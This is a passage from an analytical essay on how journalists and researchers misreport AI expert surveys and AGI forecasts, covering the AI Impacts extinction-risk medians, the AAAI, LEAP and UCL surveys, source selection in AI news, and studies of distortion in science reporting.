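| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to the subtitle, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity" among "the people who should really know".

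Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked people about dates, not about a threat. He had called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that people who chose a distant date weren't worried. Russell was a counterexample, because he had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried.

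Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Bostrom had cited a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers that did ask about harm. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or extremely bad for humanity. That figure covers outcomes much milder than extinction, because it includes "on balance bad". They joked that Etzioni could have used the answers to his own survey for the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline would also have been wrong, because expecting something to happen one day is different from thinking that nothing could prevent it.

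In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said his own article "offered unique data" on the risk of AI. But he didn't address the objection that none of the data was about risk. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

Only six of the 80 fellows in the survey expected superintelligence within 25 years, so "Few AI experts expect superintelligence by 2041" would have been an accurate headline. AI Impacts cites Etzioni's article under a softer title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", although the web address still has the original wording. The softer title has the same fault as the original because it is also about a threat.

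### "Half of AI researchers"

People debating AI often claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 162 of them answered the question the claim is based on.

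That question asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, so about 81 of the 162 people gave 10% or more.

AI Impacts picked at random which respondents saw the question, so even a sample of 162 estimates a share near 50% to within about eight percentage points. That margin applies only to people willing to take the survey, and about five in six of those contacted didn't respond.

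The wording is a bigger problem. "Extinction" leaves out disempowerment, which could mean that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The claim also omits the result from another version of the question. AI Impacts asked a separate random group of 149 people how likely "future AI advances" of any kind were to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 5%.

These two results are logically inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from AI advances in general can't be less likely than extinction from losing control. Perhaps the mention of losing control gave people a concrete story to imagine, which made extinction seem more probable. Anyone who cites only the 10% is using the higher of two medians from the same survey.

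### The critics and AI Impacts' reply

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and received 2,778 responses. The critics remained unconvinced, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects many of their objections.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, turned down his invitation after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the six venues didn't include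 the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that people who answer emails from strangers tend to be junior or keen to be heard.

Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that asking for the probability of a catastrophe treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks are.

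The last part of that objection is unfair to the survey as a whole, because AI Impacts also asked 1,345 people how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. This result got much less attention than the one about extinction.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In response to the claim that most respondents skipped the extinction questions, she explains that each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, and that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In 2023 about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, which she considers typical or high for such a large survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so it shouldn't have attracted people worried about extinction. As for the funders,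 she says that money for this work is easy to find and that much of it went on paying respondents $50 each to make the sample *less* biased.

Grace also argues that the main result doesn't depend on one wording. Every respondent got a question about "extremely bad" outcomes and one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the other three.

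Grace's best evidence is the answers from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They were unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of AI, yet their median estimate was also 5%, so it is hard to argue that worried volunteers produced the result. But these answers also support another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents weren't doing a careful risk analysis. The survey is therefore good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but poor evidence that the true chance is 5%. Grace largely agrees, and calls the forecasts "rough estimates".

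She also admits that it isn't clear what outcomes the respondents had in mind. Some mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments, and she warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Many headlines about the 2023 survey shortened it this way.

### What the 5% means

One of those headlines was Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*. "Wipe out" omits disempowerment, and the 5% is a median, but the headline presents it as what researchers in general believe. The article's opening sentence attributes "a 5% chance" to a majority, but that majority answered *at least* 5%, and many of them gave much higher figures.

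Semafor next reports that nearly 58% of the researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences", but nobody asked them to agree or disagree. According to Grace and colleagues, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more, assuming that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Someone who answered 2% also thinks that AI *could* cause a catastrophe. At least 64% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above zero, so Semafor's figure is too low for the share who think a catastrophe is possible. The article also leaves out that 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

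The research paper itself describes one result inconsistently. Its abstract reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave "at least" a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A later passage describes the 51% as people who answered "greater than" 10%. That can't be right, because the median answer to that question was 10%, and it would have been higher if more than half had answered above 10%, so reporters should use "at least".

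Reporting the mean instead of the median can triple the figure. For the broad question about extinction or disempowerment, the 2023 median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. If five hypothetical researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median would be the middle answer, 5%, and the mean would be 81 divided by 5, or 16.2%. Most of that mean would come from the single answer of 65%.

Both statistics are correct. The median is the answer of a person in the middle of the group, and the mean also reflects how worried the most worried people are. A reader who sees only one will get a misleading idea of the answers, and printing both would take only a few more words. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long review of possible dangers, gives only a mean, 14.4% for the next 100 years, and cites Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI for it instead of the survey.

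### 2047 or 2116

Wording affects dates even more than probabilities. As the first section noted, the 2023 survey gave 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The way AI Impacts asked for the date also affected the answers.

| Milestone | How respondents gave their forecast | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | They named the year for a given probability | About 2040 |
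| Every task | They gave the probability for a given year | About 2057 |
| Every task | Both groups combined | 2047 |
| Every occupation | Both groups combined | 2116 |

The first two rows differ by 17 years even though both concern the same milestone. One group might be asked "In how many years will there be a 50% chance?", and the other "What is the chance within 20 years?" A person with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to both, so the gap suggests that many respondents were forming their views while answering.

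The gap between tasks and occupations is much harder to explain. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they note that the questions had different lead-ins. People who got the occupation question had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. This may have made them think about the hardest cases. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

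The combined dates also depend on the analysis. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, not the date given by the middle respondent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

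News outlets tended to choose the earlier date, 2047. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* used it and added that the chance could reach 10% in three years. PYMNTS put 2047 in its headline. A sceptic commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* cited only 2116, as evidence that experts are far more cautious than company leaders. Each reported a real result, but readers could not tell that both dates came from the same survey. A fair report needs both dates, or at least a warning that a similar question produced a date 69 years earlier or later.

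### More recent surveys

AAAI (2025), published in March, is a long report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers that included Etzioni, Russell and Dietterich. The panel also surveyed the society's wider community and received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Attention went to the finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

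It is unclear how many people the 76% represents. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body, and 36% chose the theme of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The chapter on physical AI includes a warning about this self-selection. If the AGI questions were as popular as the ones on reasoning, the 76% would represent about 200 people, or 42% of everyone who took the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who criticize other people's survey methods, give the 76% alongside the total of 475 without mentioning that respondents chose their themes.

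Journalists also changed the question and who answered it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributes the view to "a panel of hundreds", which merges the 24 panellists with the survey's respondents. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* replaces "current AI approaches" with language models, and the survey's respondents with most AI researchers. The question was whether scaling would be enough. Someone who answered "unlikely" could still expect a combination of scaling and new ideas to produce AGI within a few years, and might not think the field is on the wrong path.

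*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of 339 "carefully chosen" experts, who answer new questions every month. Regular questions make it easier to track how their views change, but the results depend on whom the institute chose.

The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first LEAP report. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would judge AI progress in 2030, then presented the answers as the chances of each scenario. A panellist who is sure that 23 of every 100 colleagues will describe progress as "rapid" would answer 23%, but see almost no chance that the panel as a whole will call progress rapid. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that readers spotted the mistake and that the institute revised the report. By then other people were repeating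 the number. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of the fastest scenario by 2030.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* covered the same panel. The article treats "Superintelligence or AGI" as one thing, although forecasters often expect them to arrive years apart. It also leaves readers to assume that the average expert is the better guide. That is debatable, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks.

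The panel's AGI forecast from spring 2026 is also easy to misread, because its dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance by 2039, a median of 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century lowers the 25% and 75% figures to roughly 20% and 60%. The superforecasters' median was 2047, the same date as in the AI Impacts survey, but the two groups answered at different times and about different milestones, and only the superforecasters' date assumes that the milestone arrives this century. A reporter could mistake the matching dates for two groups independently reaching the same forecast.

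The UCL survey led to the most reassuring and least justified headline. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and classified 3,718 written answers. About 3% were about existential risk. In April 2026, Intelligibberish reported this under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*.

Asking people for their greatest worry doesn't measure how many people have a particular worry. Only 10.6% gave the most common answer, malicious use, but that doesn't mean the other 89% are unconcerned about it. A researcher could put a 10% chance on extinction and still name misinformation as their greatest worry, so the result doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys. The result also depends on how the team categorized answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately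 from existential risk. Together the five categories come to 12%, though some answers may appear in more than one.

The article's subtitle accurately says that almost nobody ranks existential risk as their *top* concern. But the text describes the respondents as "the people actually building the systems", when 77% of them worked at universities or research organisations. Their answers, collected in June and July 2024, were also almost two years old. The team had published its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), in March 2025, and Tech Brew (2025) had covered it the following month.

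The researchers are partly responsible. One of them, Karanam, answered her own headline, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not", but none of the survey's questions could support this. The research paper more carefully reports that 3% "prioritise" existential risks. It also acknowledges that although 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, the team hadn't defined AGI, so each respondent had to decide what the term meant.

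UCL and AI Impacts give different response rates for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL report 7.6%, while Grace of AI Impacts reports 4% and compares it with 15% for her own survey. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. Those who started make up 7.6% of those invited, and those analysed make up about 4%. Grace's 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the closer comparison. By that measure, AI Impacts' response rate was about twice UCL's, rather than the almost fourfold difference suggested by the 4% figure.

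Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. This result isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which 35% of respondents preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. AI Impacts asked what pace would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, rather than what they wanted done. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two very different policies. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, but showing this would require asking similar people the same question.

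## Whose forecasts get reported

A news report can quote every expert accurately and still mislead readers about what experts think, because the reporter chooses whom to quote. Suppose eleven researchers give these median dates for AGI: 2028, 2029, 2031, 2035, 2038, 2042, 2046, 2050, 2060, 2075 and 2100. A reporter who phones the first three can truthfully write that three experts expect AGI by 2031, while one who phones the last three can write that AGI is at least three decades away. Readers of either article would be unlikely to guess that the middle date of the eleven is 2042.

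To catch this, a reader can compare the quoted forecasts with a survey that asked much the same question, and see where they fall among the answers. The reader needs the survey's spread, such as the share of people who gave each answer, as well as its median.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites both prominent individuals and a survey of AI researchers. It reports the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's 10–25%, along with warnings from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In the survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The other 62% must have given it less than 10%, so Bengio and Amodei are both more worried than most respondents.

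*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a story for the news agency AFP, quoted Altman's claim that AGI was "coming into view" and Amodei's that it "could come as early as 2026". It also reported the AAAI survey, in which 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Including the survey is better than quoting the two chief executives alone, but the two are only loosely comparable, because the survey question was about a method and Amodei gave a date.

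Barfield also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, on a possible reason for the gap between companies and universities. He suggests that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. If so, a reporter who phones only companies will hear earlier dates than the field as a whole expects, and one who phones only universities will hear later ones.

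### Who journalists turn to

*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, provides the best-known figures on sourcing. It examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and universities 17%.

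In *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen then argued that such coverage in British outlets shapes readers' expectations through its choice of sources and the comparisons it draws. They say it leads readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could solve nearly any problem. Readers could therefore come to expect something like AGI from stories about ordinary products, even if nobody in those stories made a forecast. The researchers relied on close reading, which can show how this happens but not how often.

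Vague wording may add to the effect. Kaiser found in *“AI” discourse as misinformation* that American journalists mostly write just "AI", whether they mean AGI or today's chatbots. Kaiser argues that this lets companies define the term to suit themselves.

The Reuters Institute's later factsheet, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, examined which academics get into the news. The researchers listed the 150 most cited AI scholars at British universities and the 150 most cited at US universities, then counted how often 114 major news outlets mentioned each one in connection with AI between 1980 and September 2019.

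| Scholars | Share of academic citations | Share of news mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned, UK | 9.1% | 76.9% |
| Ten most mentioned, US | 7.9% | 70% |
| Ten most cited, UK | 27.4% | 7.5% |
| Ten most cited, US | 20.2% | 3.6% |
| Those with industry ties, both countries | 18.3% | 64.8% |

More than half of the scholars in each country had no mentions. The percentages are shares of the mentions these 300 people received, not of all mentions of experts in the news.

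Other researchers have misreported the main finding, which is that the ten most mentioned scholars take up 70% of the media space. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) attributes that share to the ten "most cited" scholars, which would mean that journalists were going to the academics whose work other academics use most. The ten most cited scholars actually got hardly any attention.

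The factsheet's interviews with British technology journalists suggest why the same few names keep appearing. One said that after finding someone who "speaks well", reporters "stick to them for maybe too long". A tabloid reporter described rewriting articles with information that others had gathered, so a researcher who appears in one story soon appears in several. Companies also send out a lot of publicity, which may bring their researchers more coverage. But technology companies hire academics who are already famous, so the fame may come before the industry ties.

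Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked at New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. The newspaper tended to present industry staff as "experts" on what the technology could do, but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Some of this imbalance is natural, since a story about a company's product or lawsuit has to quote the company. It becomes a problem when the same people are the main sources on when AGI will arrive.

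These studies give good reason to think that company staff and a few well-known academics are overrepresented in AI news. But none of them counted forecasts, so they can't show how far this shifts the predicted dates that readers see.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

Selection also affects which forecasts people remember. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years and 42% chose more than 50.

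The middle answer was about 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost all later surveys gave a shorter wait of 30 to 40 years. The options were coarse, so some people who chose 50 years may have had 35 in mind. Since no such system existed by 2022, only the most cautious 42% can still be right.

The famous predictions of the period, such as Simon's twenty years and the three to eight years that *Life* attributed to Minsky, were very different from the poll's answers. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that an explosion in machine-made science would come in 1978. Even the 15 years that Minsky's colleagues reportedly preferred was shorter than nearly three-quarters of the answers in the poll.

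Cautious statements from the time are much less memorable. In a widely read 1960 paper, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military value before 1980. He expected people to work in partnership with computers for perhaps 15 years before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". A range that wide is almost impossible to get wrong, so nobody would include it in a list of failed predictions.

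Timing explains part of the contrast. Simon's forecast and Minsky's undisputed ones came five to fifteen years before the poll, and the field had suffered several disappointments in between. The poll also has weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article gives little detail about the method and it isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

Still, public statements seem bolder than survey answers. Grace makes this point about a collection of published predictions that has only eleven others from before 1980, compared with the 63 respondents she counts in Michie's poll. Anyone who judges the early field by its published predictions therefore relies on a small and unusually optimistic minority.

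Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used an earlier version of much the same material. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. One popular explanation is that such a date makes a forecaster's work sound important but falls too late to embarrass them during their career. Selection could produce the same pattern, because people who expect AI in 20 years have much more reason to write a book about it, or publish a date, than people who expect it in 70.

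### Company leaders and their records

The critic Gary Marcus argues that the press repeats company leaders' forecasts without checking how their earlier ones turned out. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), he compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year".

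Marcus considers this the same prediction with the date moved from 2025 to 2027. He complains that reporters usually print the new date without mentioning the old one, as they did for a decade with Musk's forecasts about driverless cars. His example is a report in The Information that repeated predictions involving a billion humanoid robots without evaluating them. He adds that Musk's errors always favour his companies' share prices, and that political reporters would routinely ask about both his record and his motive. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have similarly criticised journalists for treating company spokespeople as neutral.

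Marcus is right about the pattern, although Musk's two milestones aren't identical. The newer one covers only digital work but requires superhuman ability at all of it. It is less certain that most reporters fail to challenge Musk, because Marcus gives examples, not a count. He names two journalists who challenged company leaders, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* and Ronan Farrow in *The New Yorker*. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) also did what Marcus asks by reminding readers that Musk had earlier promised AGI by 2025.

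Checking a forecaster's record, like checking a quotation, requires care about which milestone each statement refers to. Marcus criticises *TIME* for a soft interview in which Altman said that a year earlier he hadn't thought superintelligence was coming soon. Marcus objects that 13 months before, Altman said GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. The two statements don't conflict, because matching someone with a PhD is far short of superintelligence.

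Company leaders' records also vary. Musk's predicted dates for AGI have been wrong, and Amodei's forecast about AI writing code was months too early. In Todd's comparison of forecasts with actual progress, company leaders were slightly too optimistic and AI experts too cautious. A reporter who discounted company forecasts a little would have given readers a better picture of the past two years than one who ignored them all.

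Sceptics have track records too. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, though he graded them himself. In the same post he wrote that many would agree scaling had reached "diminishing returns". That judgement looks weaker now, since the length of the tasks AI can complete grew faster in early 2026 than even the AI Futures Project had expected. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked how another widely cited sceptic's predictions had turned out. Luu had earlier done the same for well-known futurists and found them generally wrong. An article that gives Musk's record but presents his critics as simply correct is incomplete.

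### Talk of extinction

Another complaint is that the press gives too much attention to people who think AI will kill everyone. The media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made it for years, and Marcus makes it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus thinks Coxon is a good source on what people inside those companies believe, but has no special knowledge of how AI could wipe out a species. He writes that journalists too rarely make that distinction. He also argues that a decade of such warnings has made the companies richer, because investors hear that the technology is powerful.

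Some academics suspect that the companies do this on purpose. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Barfield that company bosses present AI as so dangerous that only they can operate it. Marcus, however, accepts that the fear is sincere. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. Reporters who describe such warnings as a sales pitch are probably misreporting the motive, at least for researchers like Hubinger, even if his estimate is wrong.

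His figure is not a fringe one, since 38% of respondents in the 2023 survey also gave 10% or more. But their estimates, unlike his, had no ten-year deadline, so his forecast is bolder than it first appears.

Extinction doesn't seem to dominate AI news as a whole. Nielsen reviews several studies in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and concludes that coverage is "industry-led and generally positive". But his evidence includes the 2018 study, and the tone has changed since then. Ryazanov and colleagues analysed 5,846 articles that 18 popular free news sites published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Coverage rose tenfold, and writers linked AI more closely with danger.

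*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of six countries, found that the press tended to emphasise social, economic and environmental risks, so that danger need not be extinction. The complaint therefore fits some very prominent interviews better than it fits everyday coverage.

The press did not invent the worry that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Michie's poll also asked about this risk, and about half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

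### Dismissal

Some journalists and AI safety researchers think the press makes the opposite mistake and dismisses AGI too readily. In *The media reckons with AGI*, an essay written for 2025, Hashim reports that most journalists respond to AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and treat it as a marketing stunt. Yet people at AI companies were sincerely trying to build it, many expected to succeed within two years, and independent scientists such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton took the prospect seriously. Hashim argues that if they were right, a few companies would be making decisions for all of humanity while the public knew almost nothing about it. Stuart Russell's complaint about the Terminator pictures is related, because such pictures make a serious forecast look silly.

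In *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, the critic Max Read says that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American papers are "unquestionably non-skeptics". Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose of the New York Times had both just told readers to expect AGI soon. Read would like journalists to drop the term "AGI", since it has no agreed definition and promoting it helps companies raise money. In March 2025 Marcus listed 17 sceptics besides himself whose views, he said, the New York Times's commentators rarely mentioned. He praised the paper's news reporters, however.

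Hashim and Read can both be right, because Hashim is describing journalists in general and Read is describing a handful of famous columnists. Neither counted articles. Hashim also helps run an organisation that funds AI journalism, so has an interest in newsrooms doing more of it.

The two years Hashim mentioned have now passed. Jensen Huang says AGI is here, but the AI Futures Project says AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything is still to come, so the boldest insiders were probably too early. The advice to take rapid progress seriously has held up much better. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. AI helped prove it in November 2026. Readers who had heard only that talk of rapid progress was marketing would have been poorly prepared for the proof.

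### False balance

False balance means giving two views equal space when the evidence or expert opinion overwhelmingly favours one. Hashim's model case is coverage of climate change. After the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the U.S. Senate about it in 1988, journalists spent decades presenting both sides of a question on which scientists largely agreed.

The comparison works only in part, because AI researchers have no such agreement about when AGI will come or how dangerous it will be. Quoting people who disagree therefore represents the field correctly, but it is difficult to choose which people to quote. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with two prominent researchers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. A reader who saw only these two estimates and averaged them would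 get about 50%, ten times the median of 5% in the 2023 survey.

Quoting experts in proportion to survey results also has problems. The same paper found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A survey of the whole field therefore includes many people who have barely studied the question, while a survey of safety specialists would include many who chose the subject because they were already worried. A reporter has to decide which group's opinion counts and should tell readers which one was chosen.

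Labels such as "sceptic" can also make an article look more balanced than it is. Barfield uses LeCun as a counterweight to Altman and Amodei because LeCun doubts that scaling up language models will lead to human-level AI. But Hashim reports that LeCun expects AGI within a decade or two, or between about 2034 and 2044 counting from the end of 2024. Both dates are earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median of 2050. Definitions differ, but an article that balanced Amodei's date with LeCun's would probably be quoting two people who expect AGI sooner than the typical expert on that panel.

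## How often science news distorts its sources, and where the errors enter

Most of the misreported forecasts described so far came to light because they were famous or because someone complained, so they show how errors happen but not how often. Measuring the frequency would require comparing a representative sample of news reports about AI forecasts with the original statements, and nobody seems to have published such an audit.

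The closest studies measure the tone of coverage, which doesn't show whether an article reported a forecast accurately. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI that three leading American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022. They found the coverage mostly cautious, and more positive when only a tool's developers or vendors were discussing it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, which also found less hype than critics had assumed. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* looks for specific faults and lists 19 in one New York Times article about an educational product, but a single article can't show how often such faults occur.

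Researchers have studied science news in general much more closely than coverage of AI forecasts, usually by comparing a finding in a paper with the sentence that reports it. Two of the changes they measure also happen to forecasts. Reports change how certain a claim is, as when "could" becomes "will", and how general it is, as when a finding about fathers becomes one about parents, or Karpathy's forecast about agents becomes one about AGI. Many of these studies also count correlations reported as causes, an error with no close equivalent in forecasts, but these counts are the best evidence of who introduces errors. None of the studies covers dates, medians or assumptions, which caused most of the trouble with *AI 2027*, so their percentages are only a rough guide to forecasts.

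### How often a finding changes

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compares 800 pairs of sentences, each with one from a paper in medicine, biology, psychology or computer science and one from a news story or tweet about the same finding. People with a degree in a relevant field rated each sentence's certainty on a four-level scale and judged which of the two was more general.

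| Change from paper to report | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| More specific | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| Much more sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Became a claim of cause | 14.2% | 12.4% |

The study's best-known figures are that 60% of findings changed in certainty and 49% became more general. Both figures combine news with tweets, and the 60% includes changes in either direction. About 33% of findings became more certain, so about 27% must have become less certain.

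In computer science, the field closest to AI forecasting, 43.5% of findings became more certain, compared with 29–32% in the other three fields. This result is worrying for AI news, but it is one of the least reliable in the study because the raters often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was about 0.2 for both certainty and generality, and only 0.15 for certainty in computer science.

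Disagreement between raters matters because a rating error can look like a change in the text. Suppose the final rating of each sentence is right 80% of the time, and the errors fall evenly on the other three levels. Two sentences that express the same certainty would then get the same rating only about 65% of the time, so about 35% of unchanged findings would appear to have changed. Wührl and colleagues combined several people's ratings and gave more weight to the reliable raters, which must have reduced these errors, but it is unclear by how much.

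The choice of pairs also raises the figures. Wührl and colleagues left out reports that were almost identical to the paper, since these were too easy for their purposes. An estimate of how often news reports change a finding would need to include them.

An earlier and much larger study seems to contradict this one. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, used software to match 1.1 million pairs of findings from 12,147 papers and 26,784 news stories and estimate how strongly each finding was worded. Journalists tended to make findings sound less certain than the papers' abstracts did. But they overstated findings from the limitations sections, where scientists explain the weaknesses of their work.

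These results are compatible. Suppose a paper states a finding at level 4 on a certainty scale in its abstract and at level 2 in its limitations section, and a journalist reports it at level 3. The report is less certain than the abstract but more certain than the limitations section, possibly because the journalist read both and struck a fair balance. The two studies also summarise the data differently. Wührl and colleagues counted how many findings changed, whereas Wright and colleagues looked at the average change. If a third of findings become more certain and a quarter become less so, many have changed but the average has barely moved.

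A sentence can be both bolder and more cautious than its source. In an example from Wührl and colleagues, a paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. A report on the paper said that parents who talk to kids about their weight "could" cause eating disorders. It widened the group from fathers to parents and turned a correlation into a cause, but it also added the hedge "could".

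A forecast's headline can also be more certain than its text. The AI Futures Project's headline in November 2026 put the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", while the text gave odds and an assumption. An article saying that it will probably happen in 2027 would understate the headline but overstate the text, because it omits the assumption. A fair check has to compare the article with the whole forecast.

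### Errors in the source and the press release

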